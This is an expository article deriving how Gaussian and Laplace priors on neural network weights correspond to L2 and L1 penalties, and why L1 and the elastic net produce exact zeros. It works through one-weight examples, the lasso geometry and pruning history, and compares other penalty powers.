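# Gaussian and L1 priors over neural network weights, and their effect on sparsity

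## How a prior over weights becomes a penalty term

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network with enough weights can match its examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so practitioners usually add a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. The same penalty can be derived in Bayesian statistics from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that expresses which values are plausible before any data come in. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that prior.

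Most practitioners use one of two priors. A Gaussian prior (the bell curve, centred on zero) gives a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, known as the L2 penalty or weight decay. A Laplace prior, a two-sided exponential with a sharp peak at zero, gives a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, known as the L1 penalty. The choice affects sparsity, meaning how many weights end up exactly zero, because an L1 penalty can produce exact zeros and an L2 penalty on the weights does not. The main practical reason to want sparse networks is that they need less memory and computation. The Gaussian is still the default. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe an isotropic Gaussian, one with the same width for every weight, as the standard choice for Bayesian neural networks. *Gaussian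 Neural Networks* (2026) treats weight decay as the established default in ordinary training.

### A small network and its posterior

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x;\mathbf{w}) = v_1\tanh(a_{11}x_1 + a_{12}x_2 + b_1) + v_2\tanh(a_{21}x_1 + a_{22}x_2 + b_2) + c$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset called a bias, and passes the result through tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden units plus another bias. This is called a feed-forward network because signals run only from input to output. It has six weights and three biases. Larger networks repeat this pattern. *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the ℓ1 Regularization* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a deep network as a chain of layers, each with its own weight matrix and bias vector.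 Below, $w$ is a single weight and $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of all the weights.

Suppose the training set $D$ has $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$. The likelihood $p(D\mid\mathbf{w})$ is the probability of the observed targets given particular weights. For a network that predicts a number, we usually assume that each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, so weights that bring the outputs closer to the targets make those targets more probable. For a network that classifies inputs, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct classes.

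Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior $p(\mathbf{w})$:

$$p(\mathbf{w}\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w})}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) calls the denominator the marginal likelihood or evidence. It averages the likelihood over all weight settings in proportion to their prior probability, so it does not depend on $\mathbf{w}$.

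A full Bayesian treatment uses the whole posterior to average the predictions of all the plausible networks, whereas ordinary training produces one network. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the weight vector at which the posterior density is highest, links the two approaches. In practice the link is approximate, because a neural network's posterior usually has many peaks and training may settle on any of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe standard training with weight decay as an approximation to the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior.

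### Taking the negative logarithm

Logarithms turn products into sums, and a minus sign turns a search for the highest point into a search for the lowest. Applied to Bayes' rule, the two steps give

$$-\log p(\mathbf{w}\mid D) = -\log p(D\mid\mathbf{w}) \;-\; \log p(\mathbf{w}) \;+\; \log p(D)$$

The last term is constant in $\mathbf{w}$, so removing it does not change which weights minimize the objective. Of the two remaining terms, one measures misfit to the data and the other depends only on the weights. Williams (1994) sets out this correspondence between priors and penalty terms for neural networks in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*.

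The misfit term is the usual training loss. For Gaussian noise, it is $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i;\mathbf{w}))^2$, the scaled squared error. For classification, it is the cross-entropy, the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct classes, as *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) notes.

The penalty comes from the prior. If the weights are independent under the prior, their joint density is a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per weight. For a Gaussian centred on zero,

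$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}w^2\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(w) = \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}w^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is the precision of the prior, which is one divided by its variance. A strong penalty is a narrow prior. For a Laplace density,

$$p(w) = \tfrac{\lambda_1}{2}\exp(-\lambda_1|w|) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(w) = \lambda_1|w| + \text{constant}$$

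and $1/\lambda_1$ is the average absolute size of a weight under the prior.

A Laplace prior penalizes large weights less than a Gaussian prior with the same standard deviation does, and small weights more. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, then $\lambda_2 = 25$ and $\lambda_1 \approx 7.07$. A weight of 1 adds 12.5 to the loss under the Gaussian and about 7.1 under the Laplace. A weight of 0.02 adds 0.005 under the Gaussian and about 0.14 under the Laplace, some 28 times as much.

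Multiplying the two densities adds the two penalties:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}w^2 - \lambda_1|w|\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(w) = \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}w^2 + \lambda_1|w| + \text{constant}$$

Statisticians call this combined penalty the elastic net, and the density the elastic-net prior. Hans and Liu (2025), in *Sampling the Bayesian Elastic Net*, describe the prior as pieces of Gaussian curves joined at zero. Completing the square shows that for positive $w$ the density follows the right-hand tail of a Gaussian centred at $-\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, and for negative $w$ it follows the mirror image, with a kink where the two pieces meet. The product is narrower than either factor. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the Gaussian factor alone has a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace factor alone about 1.41, and the product about 0.69. When both penalties are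 present, the prior's width depends on both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so neither can be read as a width on its own.

The same algebra applies to models other than neural networks. *Empirical-Bayes Elastic-Net Computation for Exponential Random Graph Models* (2026) matches penalties to priors in the same way for statistical models of social and other networks, and notes that normalising constants do not change the location of the maximum. That holds only while the penalty strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ stay fixed. The elastic-net prior's normalising constant depends on both through an integral with no closed form, and Hans and Liu attribute to that integral much of the difficulty of inferring $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ from data.

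Leaving a parameter unpenalised is equivalent to giving it a flat prior. Williams leaves the biases unpenalised, arguing that a bias only shifts a unit's input, so no value should be preferred. Shen and colleagues also leave them unpenalised, citing evidence that penalising biases can make a network underfit.

### From penalty strength to prior width

The derivation sums the loss over all the examples, but most training code averages it, so the same penalty strength corresponds to a different prior. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) give the matching penalty for a loss averaged over $n$ examples as $-\frac{1}{n}\log p(\mathbf{w})$. Multiplying this penalty by $n$ gives the negative log prior.

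*Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) used a weight decay coefficient of $\lambda = 0.0005$ in its experiments. With a penalty term of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ and a training set of 50,000 examples, this value gives a prior precision of $50{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 25$, so the variance is 1/25 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Training with these settings amounts to assuming that about 95% of the weights lie between −0.4 and 0.4.

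The same λ corresponds to a different prior when $n$ changes. The table keeps λ at 0.0005 and also shows the Laplace prior implied by an averaged loss with the penalty $\lambda|w|$.

| Training examples | Gaussian precision | Gaussian standard deviation | Laplace mean absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 500,000 | 250 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

If λ stays fixed, ten times as much data shrinks the Gaussian prior's width by a factor of about 3.2 and the Laplace prior's by a factor of 10. This is odd from a Bayesian point of view, since a prior should not depend on how much data will arrive. To keep the Gaussian prior's standard deviation at 0.2 when moving from 50,000 to 500,000 examples, λ has to fall to 0.00005.

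Here $n$ is the size of the full training set. Training usually estimates the loss from a small batch, but Wenzel and colleagues stress that the log prior scales with $1/n$ whatever the batch size. The implied prior also depends on the factor of one half. If the code adds $\lambda w^2$ rather than $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the same λ implies a precision of 50 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

Code for squared-error losses often leaves out the factor $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$, so the penalty strength absorbs the noise level. For a Laplace prior with mean absolute value $s$ and a plain sum of squared errors, Shen and colleagues derive an L1 strength of $2\sigma^2/s$. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples this strength even though the prior is unchanged. In regression, recovering the prior from a reported penalty strength therefore requires knowing the assumed noise level. Cross-entropy has no such free scale,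 so the penalty strength converts directly to a prior.

A precision of 25 is an ordinary value. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) chose precisions by maximising an approximation to the marginal likelihood and got 18.9 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 32.7 for FashionMNIST (clothing) and 68.1 for CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The corresponding standard deviations are roughly 0.23, 0.17 and 0.12. A different network architecture could need a different prior width for the same images.

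### What "a Gaussian prior with an L1 penalty" can mean

The phrase is ambiguous, and the readings have different consequences for sparsity.

Sometimes the loss contains both terms, as when someone adds an L1 term to weight decay. The prior then changes from a Gaussian to the elastic-net density, which has a kink at zero, and the L1 term can produce weights that are exactly zero.

Elsewhere the phrase refers to a comparison between two models, one with a Gaussian prior and the other with an L1 penalty, which corresponds to a Laplace prior. Neither model has both terms. Cheng and colleagues ran such a comparison, training image classifiers under Gaussian, Laplace and two heavier-tailed priors.

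A Gaussian prior over weights can act as an L1 penalty on some other quantity, such as a product of two weights or the output of a hidden unit. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* proves that, with independent Gaussian weights, units in the first hidden layer have Gaussian-type tails, units in the second have exponential-type tails like those of a Laplace density, and deeper units have heavier tails still. The penalty on a large second-layer output therefore grows roughly in proportion to its absolute size, even though the penalty on each weight is quadratic.

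A Gaussian prior with fixed variance never yields an L1 term on the weights, because its negative logarithm is quadratic at every width. If each weight is Gaussian but its variance is random, with an exponential distribution, then averaging over the variance gives the weight exactly a Laplace prior. Samplers for the Laplace and elastic-net priors use this identity. The L1 term in this case comes from the randomness of the variance.

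### Formal and structural regularisation

Both kinds of penalty are examples of what the older literature called formal regularisation, or formal stabilisation. Williams takes the term from John Denker and co-workers at Bell Laboratories, whose *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization* compared learning in networks to fitting a curve through data. Formal regularisation adds a term to the loss that penalises complexity, whereas structural regularisation limits the form of the model directly, by capping the degree of the polynomial in curve fitting or by using fewer connections in a neural network.

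The standard early example of the structural approach is pruning. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla measured complexity by the number of non-zero free parameters. They trained a network and used second derivatives to estimate how much setting each parameter to zero would increase the error. They then deleted the parameters with the smallest estimated effect by fixing them at zero, and retrained the network. In a digit-recognition network, they could delete about 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters with almost no change in performance on the training or test set.

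Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, compared weight decay with pruning for a linear classifier of digit images. They rotated the weights to align with the principal directions of curvature of the error surface. Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, weight decay of strength $\gamma$ multiplies the weight by $\kappa/(\kappa+\gamma)$, while pruning keeps the weight if $\kappa$ exceeds $\gamma$ and otherwise removes it. Under decay, a direction with curvature $9\gamma$ keeps 90% of its weight, and one with curvature $\gamma/9$ keeps 10%. The two methods gave similar error curves. At the best setting, the effective number of parameters was about a third of the actual number, and the test error was half what it was with almost no regularisation. An L2 penalty can thus simplify a network considerably while leaving every connection in place,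 so good generalisation is not evidence that a network is sparse.

A prior can also encode the structure of a network. Leaving out a connection amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on $w = 0$, which is the limit of a zero-mean Gaussian as its standard deviation goes to zero. Every choice of architecture is in this respect a very strong prior. Priors can also favour relations among weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cite work by Nowlan and Hinton, who used mixtures of Gaussians to give networks with many similar weights a higher prior probability, without requiring any weight to be zero.

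Williams claimed that an L1-type penalty provides both kinds of regularisation (strictly, the penalty is the logarithm of the summed absolute weights, which results from averaging over the unknown width of a Laplace prior). It penalises large weights, as formal regularisation does, and minimising it can also remove connections by setting their weights to exactly zero. This removal is a property of the MAP estimate, however. A Laplace prior is a continuous density, so despite its sharp peak at zero, it gives zero probability to a weight being exactly zero. A prior must place a point mass at zero to give a missing connection positive probability.

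## Why an L1 penalty sets weights to zero and a Gaussian prior does not

An L1 penalty has the same slope however small the weight is, while the slope of a squared (L2) penalty shrinks to zero along with the weight. Shrinking a small weight all the way to zero therefore still lowers the L1 penalty noticeably but barely changes the L2 penalty. This is why the two MAP estimates differ in sparsity, as a problem with a single weight can show.

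### One weight

Suppose that the data alone would set a weight to the value $z$, and that the misfit grows with the squared distance from $z$. Training with a penalty then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2 + \text{penalty}(w)$$

Linear regression reduces to this problem when its inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, because the squared error then splits into a separate term for each weight. Tibshirani (1996) used this case to compare the two penalties in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. He named linear regression with an L1 penalty the lasso. Statisticians call the L2 version ridge regression.

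With the L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda_2}{2}w^2$, the slope of the objective is $(w-z)+\lambda_2 w$, which equals zero at

$$w = \frac{z}{1+\lambda_2}$$

The Gaussian prior's penalty divides every weight by the same factor, so a weight becomes zero only if its unpenalized value $z$ is exactly zero, however strong the penalty is. With $z = 0.3$ and $\lambda_2 = 99$, for example, the weight is 0.003.

The L1 penalty $\lambda_1|w|$ has no derivative at zero, so we have to treat positive and negative weights separately. For positive $w$ the slope is $w - z + \lambda_1$, which equals zero at $w = z - \lambda_1$. That point is positive only if $z > \lambda_1$. In the same way, a negative solution $w = z + \lambda_1$ exists only if $z < -\lambda_1$. When $z$ lies between $-\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_1$, neither solution exists, the objective rises in both directions from zero, and the minimum is at $w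 = 0$. One formula covers all three cases:

$$w = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z|-\lambda_1,\,0)$$

This operation, called soft thresholding, moves $z$ towards zero by $\lambda_1$ and sets it to zero if it would cross. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) derives the same formula by allowing $|w|$ any slope from −1 to 1 at zero, where it has no single derivative. The solution is zero whenever one of these slopes, multiplied by $\lambda_1$, balances the slope of the misfit at zero.

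With both penalties, the slope for positive $w$ is $w - z + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 w$, and the solution is soft thresholding followed by division:

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z|-\lambda_1,\,0)}{1+\lambda_2}$$

For $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the three formulas give these weights:

| Penalty | $z = 0.8$ | $z = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| L1 only | 0.3 | 0 |
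| Both | 0.15 | 0 |

When $z = 0.3$ and a weight has already shrunk to 0.01, moving it to zero raises the misfit by about 0.003. This lowers the L1 penalty by 0.005, which more than offsets the increase, but lowers the L2 penalty by only 0.00005.

Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) give a mechanical analogy in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*. A spring holds an object above the ground. If a second spring pulls the object down, its pull weakens as the object descends, so the object never reaches the ground. If gravity pulls the object down instead, the force is the same at every height, so a heavy enough object comes to rest on the ground.

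The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because it has a kink at zero. Tibshirani connects the lasso's tendency to give estimates that are either large or zero with the Laplace density's extra mass near zero and in the tails, but mass near zero is not enough. For any Laplace density, a sufficiently narrow Gaussian puts more probability close to zero and still produces no exact zeros.

### The diamond and the circle

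Textbooks usually explain the zeros with a picture that Tibshirani drew for two weights. He minimised the misfit subject to a limit on the weights, $|w_1| + |w_2| \le t$, instead of adding a penalty. For a convex loss, which has no separate local minima, the two formulations give the same solutions, although the value of $t$ that matches a given $\lambda_1$ depends on the data. The allowed region is a diamond with its corners on the axes. For the L2 penalty, the limit applies to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and the region is a disc. The contours of the squared error are ellipses around the unpenalised best fit, and the solution is the point where the growing ellipses first touch the region. On the diamond they may touch at a corner, where one weight is zero, but the disc has no corners, so they usually touch it where both weights are nonzero.

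With circular contours, $t = 1$, and an unpenalised best fit at $(2,\ 0.7)$, the nearest point of the diamond is the corner $(1, 0)$, and the nearest point of the disc is about $(0.94,\ 0.33)$. That corner is the nearest point of the diamond for a wedge of best fits, but it is the nearest point of the disc only for best fits exactly on the axis.

The same reasoning works with more weights. With three, the diamond becomes a double pyramid, as *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) describes. Points at its corners have one nonzero weight, and points along its edges have two. Mairal and colleagues prove that, for $p$ weights, the best fits that project onto a given boundary point with $k$ nonzero weights form a set of dimension $p - k + 1$, so a larger set of data leads to a sparser point.

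The picture shows that zeros are possible, but not when they occur. If the best fit is at $(1,\ 0.9)$, for example, the nearest point of the diamond is $(0.55,\ 0.45)$, and neither weight is zero. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) examines what mathematical conditions would justify the usual inference that kinks at sparse points lead to sparse solutions. It looks for these conditions in the face of the region determined by the gradient of the loss at the solution.

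A two-dimensional diagram also leaves out some of the lasso's behaviour. Tibshirani shows that with three or more correlated inputs, a lasso weight can have the opposite sign to its unpenalised value. Mairal and colleagues plot a data set on which a stronger L1 penalty can give a solution with fewer zeros. The loss contours are ellipses in linear regression, but a neural network's contours can have almost any shape and may touch the diamond in several places.

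### The conditions at a minimum of a network's loss

The one-weight argument carries over to a network if we replace $w - z$ with the slope of the network's misfit. Let $E(\mathbf{w})$ be the misfit, and call $|\partial E/\partial w_j|$ the sensitivity of the data to weight $j$, which is the rate at which the misfit changes when only that weight moves. At any minimum, the slope of the misfit must balance the slope of the penalty. Williams stated these conditions for networks under each prior, and the same argument gives the conditions for the two penalties together.

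| Penalty | Sensitivity if $w_j \neq 0$ | Sensitivity if $w_j = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | $\lambda_2\lvert w_j\rvert$ | 0 |
| L1 | $\lambda_1$ | at most $\lambda_1$ |
| Both | $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2\lvert w_j\rvert$ | at most $\lambda_1$ |

Under L1, every nonzero weight has the same sensitivity, $\lambda_1$, regardless of its size, and a weight stays at zero if its sensitivity there is below $\lambda_1$. For example, if $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and a weight at zero has a sensitivity of 0.3, moving it by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the misfit lowers the misfit by about 0.003 but raises the penalty by 0.005, so the weight stays at zero. If the sensitivity is 0.7, the same move lowers the misfit by about 0.007, which outweighs the penalty, so the weight grows until its sensitivity falls to 0.5.

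At a minimum under an L2 penalty, the sensitivity of the data error to a weight is proportional to the weight's size, and a weight can be zero only if its sensitivity is exactly zero. The same is true without a penalty, so Williams concludes that Gaussian weight decay "contributes nothing towards network pruning in the strict sense".

That conclusion holds for weights taken one at a time, but networks have an exception. In a network with one hidden layer, the weights into and out of a hidden unit affect the output through their products. If they are all zero, changing one has no useful effect while the others stay at zero, so each has zero sensitivity. A strong enough L2 penalty can make such a point a minimum.

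The conditions also show how the amount of data affects sparsity. Consider a linear regression weight on an input unrelated to the target, with the input and the noise both of unit size. Its sensitivity at zero is random, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. Under a fixed Laplace prior with $\lambda_1 = 7.07$ (a standard deviation of 0.2), about 52% of such weights stay at zero when $n = 100$, but only about 6% do when $n = 10{,}000$. Keeping such weights at zero requires $\lambda_1$ to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. Code that averages the loss and keeps its penalty coefficient fixed meets this requirement automatically, because the implied $\lambda_1$ is proportional to $n$.

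These are conditions on the minimum itself. Ordinary gradient descent tends to hover around the zeros without landing on them.

### What the Gaussian factor contributes

Multiplying a Laplace prior by a Gaussian gives the elastic net penalty. The threshold stays at $\lambda_1$ because the slope of the L2 term is zero at $w = 0$, so the Gaussian factor affects only the weights that remain nonzero.

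Adding a Gaussian factor to the L1 prior gives it lighter tails, so large weights shrink much more. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, a weight whose unpenalized estimate is 8 becomes 7.5 under L1 alone and 3.75 under both. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, regarded this double shrinkage as a defect. They called the plain combination the "naïve" elastic net and found that it predicted poorly unless it was very close to either ridge regression or the lasso. They corrected this by multiplying the fitted weights by $1+\lambda_2$, which in the one-weight problem recovers exactly the soft-thresholded value. The rescaled weights are no longer the MAP estimate under the elastic-net prior. The correction also depends on the model being linear, since multiplying every weight in a tanh network by a constant changes the shape of the function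 as well as its scale.

Zou and Hastie added the L2 term mainly for its effect on correlated inputs. Suppose that two inputs are identical, so that only the sum of their weights affects the fit, and the objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-z)^2 + \lambda_1(|w_1|+|w_2|) + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

Let $z = 0.8$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.5$. Without the L2 term, the best sum is 0.3, and the objective does not depend on how the two weights divide it, so $(0.3,\ 0)$, $(0,\ 0.3)$ and $(0.15,\ 0.15)$ are all solutions. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, an equal split is best because it has the smallest sum of squares for a given sum, and the unique solution is $w_1 = w_2 = 0.1$. Here the Gaussian factor removes a possible zero without moving the threshold. It does so by changing the other weight, which changes the sensitivity that is compared with the threshold.

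The name for this tendency to give similar weights to similar inputs is the grouping effect. Zou and Hastie prove that any strictly convex penalty, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere with no straight stretches, gives identical inputs identical weights. For inputs that are merely correlated, they bound the difference between two nonzero elastic-net weights of the same sign:

$$|w_i - w_j| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}\sum_k |y_k|$$

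where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two inputs (scaled to unit length) and the $y_k$ are the centred targets. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.98 reduces the bound to a fifth.

Bornn, Gottardo and Doucet (2010), in *Grouping Priors and the Bayesian Elastic Net*, tested the effect on simulated data with 12 observations and 10 inputs, including one pair with a correlation of 0.85 and another with 0.95. Over 1,500 repetitions, the lasso was unreliable on the paired inputs. They illustrate the scale of the problem with an estimate that misses by 10 when the true weight has a magnitude of 0.5. The two true weights in each pair were equal, which favours any method that pulls weights together. If one input in each pair had been irrelevant, the grouping effect would have pulled the estimates away from the true weights.

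Hidden units can duplicate each other just as inputs can. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias send the same signal forward, and an L1 penalty on their outgoing weights does not determine how to divide the total outgoing weight between them. The penalty on the incoming weights can favor using only one unit, because the other unit's incoming weights can then go to zero too.

### What the zeros cost

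When the data do not distinguish between duplicates, which one an L1 penalty keeps is arbitrary. This matters if someone wants to interpret the surviving weights. Zou and Hastie give an example from genetics, where a data set may contain thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples, and genes in the same biological pathway tend to be strongly correlated. The lasso tends to keep one gene from such a group. When a linear model has more inputs than examples, the lasso also selects at most as many inputs as there are examples. The elastic net does not have this limit, because adding an L2 term is mathematically equivalent to adding one artificial example per weight.

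An exact zero is also weak evidence that the true weight is zero. Tibshirani simulated data sets of 20 observations from a linear model with eight weights, five of them truly zero. With one common method of choosing the penalty strength, the lasso set only 2.4 weights to zero on average. It kept all three relevant inputs in 95.5% of runs but found exactly the right set in only 2.5%, mostly because it also kept irrelevant inputs.

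An L1 penalty also biases the weights it keeps. Soft thresholding shrinks every surviving weight by $\lambda_1$, even when the data overwhelmingly support that weight. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.3 and a value of 80 becomes 79.5, so the bias is a smaller fraction of larger weights. L2 is worse for large weights because its bias grows in proportion to the weight. An L1 penalty strong enough to remove irrelevant weights can still pull the relevant ones well below their true values.

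For prediction, a Laplace prior suits problems with a few moderate effects, and a Gaussian prior suits those with many small ones. In Tibshirani's simulation with three relevant inputs, the median error was 1.93 for the lasso and 3.21 for ridge regression. When he made all eight weights equal to 0.85, the lasso's error was 4.87 and ridge regression's was 2.30.

### Other powers of the weight

L1 and L2 belong to the family of penalties $\lambda|w|^q$, each corresponding to a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda|w|^q)$. For positive $w$, the slope of the penalty is $\lambda q w^{q-1}$. As $w$ approaches zero, this slope falls to zero if $q > 1$, stays constant if $q = 1$, and rises without limit if $0 < q < 1$. The table gives the solution of the one-weight problem for the penalty $0.5|w|^q$. The first row is the L2 case with $\lambda_2 = 1$.

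| $q$ | $z = 0.3$ | $z = 0.8$ | $z = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.81 |

Lowering $q$ shrinks small weights more and large weights less, but exact zeros appear only when $q$ reaches 1. At $q = 1.1$, the solution for $z = 0.3$ is about 0.002, which is small but not zero. Zou and Hastie point out that the elastic net, which also combines properties of the L1 and L2 penalties, produces exact zeros, while penalties with $q$ between 1 and 2 do not.

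Giving up exact zeros does not necessarily make predictions worse. Bornn and colleagues compared seven methods on medical data from 97 prostate cancer patients. A prior with $q$ between 1 and 2 had the lowest test error, 0.384, compared with 0.389 for the lasso and 0.391 for unpenalised least squares, but these differences are too small to rank the priors.

When $q$ is below 1, the penalty sets some weights to exactly zero and leaves large weights nearly unchanged, but the solution is discontinuous. At $q = 0.5$, it stays at zero until $z$ reaches about 0.945, then jumps to 0.63, so a tiny change in the data can move a weight between zero and a sizeable value. As $q$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes a count of the nonzero weights, the measure of complexity that Le Cun and co-workers used for pruning. Minimising a loss with that penalty means searching over subsets of weights, which is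 computationally intractable in general, even for linear regression.

Fan and Li, in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, asked for a penalty with three properties: little bias on large weights, exact zeros for small ones, and no jumps in the estimate. Armagan, Dunson and Lee (2011), in *Generalized Double Pareto Shrinkage*, give a test for each. The bias fades if $P'(w)$, the slope of the penalty at a positive weight $w$, goes to zero for large $w$. The estimate has exact zeros if the minimum of $w + P'(w)$ is above zero, and it has no jumps if that minimum occurs at $w = 0$. For L1, $w + \lambda_1$ has its minimum of $\lambda_1$ at $w = 0$, so L1 passes the second and third tests, but it fails the first because its slope stays at $\lambda_1$. L2 passes only the third. Penalties $|w|^q$ with $q < 1$ pass the first two and fail the third, so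 no value of $q$ passes all three.

A logarithmic penalty can set small weights to zero while shrinking large ones only slightly. Armagan and colleagues derive one from a prior with a Laplace-like peak and much heavier tails. One version, $2\log(\sqrt{2}+|w|)$, sets the weight to zero when the unpenalized estimate $z$ is below about 1.41 in size, and shrinks a $z$ of 10 to 9.82. An L1 penalty with the same threshold shrinks it to 8.59. In their simulations with 50 observations, another version of the logarithmic penalty had a median error of 1.62, against 2.62 for the lasso, when the model contained five weights of size 3. When those weights were of size 1, the logarithmic penalty did worse, with a median error of 3.41 against 2.18. Its smaller bias helps when the real effects are large relative to the noise, but when they are not, it sets some of them to zero.

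The logarithmic penalty is not convex, and neither is |w|^p for any p below 1. L1, where p = 1, is the only penalty of this form that keeps the problem convex and also produces zeros, which explains much of its popularity in regression.

### Why the regression guarantees do not carry over

With a convex loss, the L1 conditions on sensitivity are sufficient as well as necessary: Mairal and colleagues prove that any weight vector satisfying them is a global minimum. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* analyses when the lasso identifies exactly the right set of nonzero weights. The proof starts from the optimality conditions of a convex program and requires the targets to be a linear function of the inputs plus noise.

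Every minimum of a neural network's loss satisfies the conditions, but the loss is not convex, so a point that satisfies them may still be a poor solution. The two-unit tanh network described earlier gives an extreme case. If all six weights are zero and the output bias equals the average target, the network predicts that average for every input, and the sensitivity of every weight is zero. The L1 conditions therefore hold for any $\lambda_1$ above zero. The point is also a local minimum, because a small change in the weights raises the penalty in proportion to its size, while any gain in fit is proportional to the square of its size. In linear regression, all the weights are zero only when $\lambda_1$ is at least as large as the greatest sensitivity at that point, and no other solution is then better. In the network, the all-zero solution can coexist with others that fit the data far better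 and have a much lower total loss.

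## Where the shape and scale of a prior come from

The exact zeros that an L1 penalty produces are only as well justified as the choice of a Laplace prior. A doctor might have a view on how large an effect to expect in a regression on medical data, but nobody has such a view about an individual weight in a neural network. Williams tried to solve this problem by deriving the shape of the prior from a symmetry of the network.

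### The argument for a Laplace prior

In the two-unit tanh network described earlier, reversing the signs of one hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight does not change the function the network computes. Since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, the unit's output changes sign, and the new outgoing weight changes it back. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, has the same symmetry if a constant is added to the next layer's bias. So for every network in which a given weight is 0.3, there is an equivalent one in which it is −0.3. Williams concludes that the prior for a weight should depend only on $|w|$.

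Many densities meet this condition, including the Gaussian. To choose among them, Williams uses maximum entropy, a principle he takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It selects, from all the densities consistent with what we know, the one with the greatest entropy, $-\int p \log p$, which measures how spread out a density is. Suppose we know only that the average of $u = |w|$ is $m$. Maximising the entropy, with multipliers $a$ and $\lambda$ for the total probability and the average, gives

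$$-\log p(u) - 1 - a - \lambda u = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(u) = \lambda e^{-\lambda u}, \qquad \lambda = 1/m$$

This is the exponential density. Splitting it evenly between positive and negative weights gives the Laplace prior.

If we fix the average of $w^2$ instead, $\lambda u$ becomes $\lambda u^2$ and the same steps give a Gaussian. Williams describes the Gaussian as the result of fixing the mean and variance of the signed weight. He correctly objects that a mean of zero does not capture the symmetry, because an asymmetric density can have a mean of zero and a symmetric one may have no mean. But if we impose the symmetry first, as he does, and then fix the average of $w^2$, we still get a Gaussian.

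Maximum entropy thus replaces the question of which density to use with the question of which average to fix:

| Average held fixed | Resulting prior | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert w\rvert$ | Laplace | L1 |
| $w^2$ | Gaussian | L2 |
| $\lvert w\rvert$ and $w^2$ | Elastic net | L1 and L2 |
| $\log(1+w^2)$ | Student-t family, including the Cauchy | Logarithmic |

(The elastic-net row requires the average of $w^2$ to be between about 1.57 and 2 times the square of the average $|w|$. Those are the ratios for a Gaussian and a Laplace density.)

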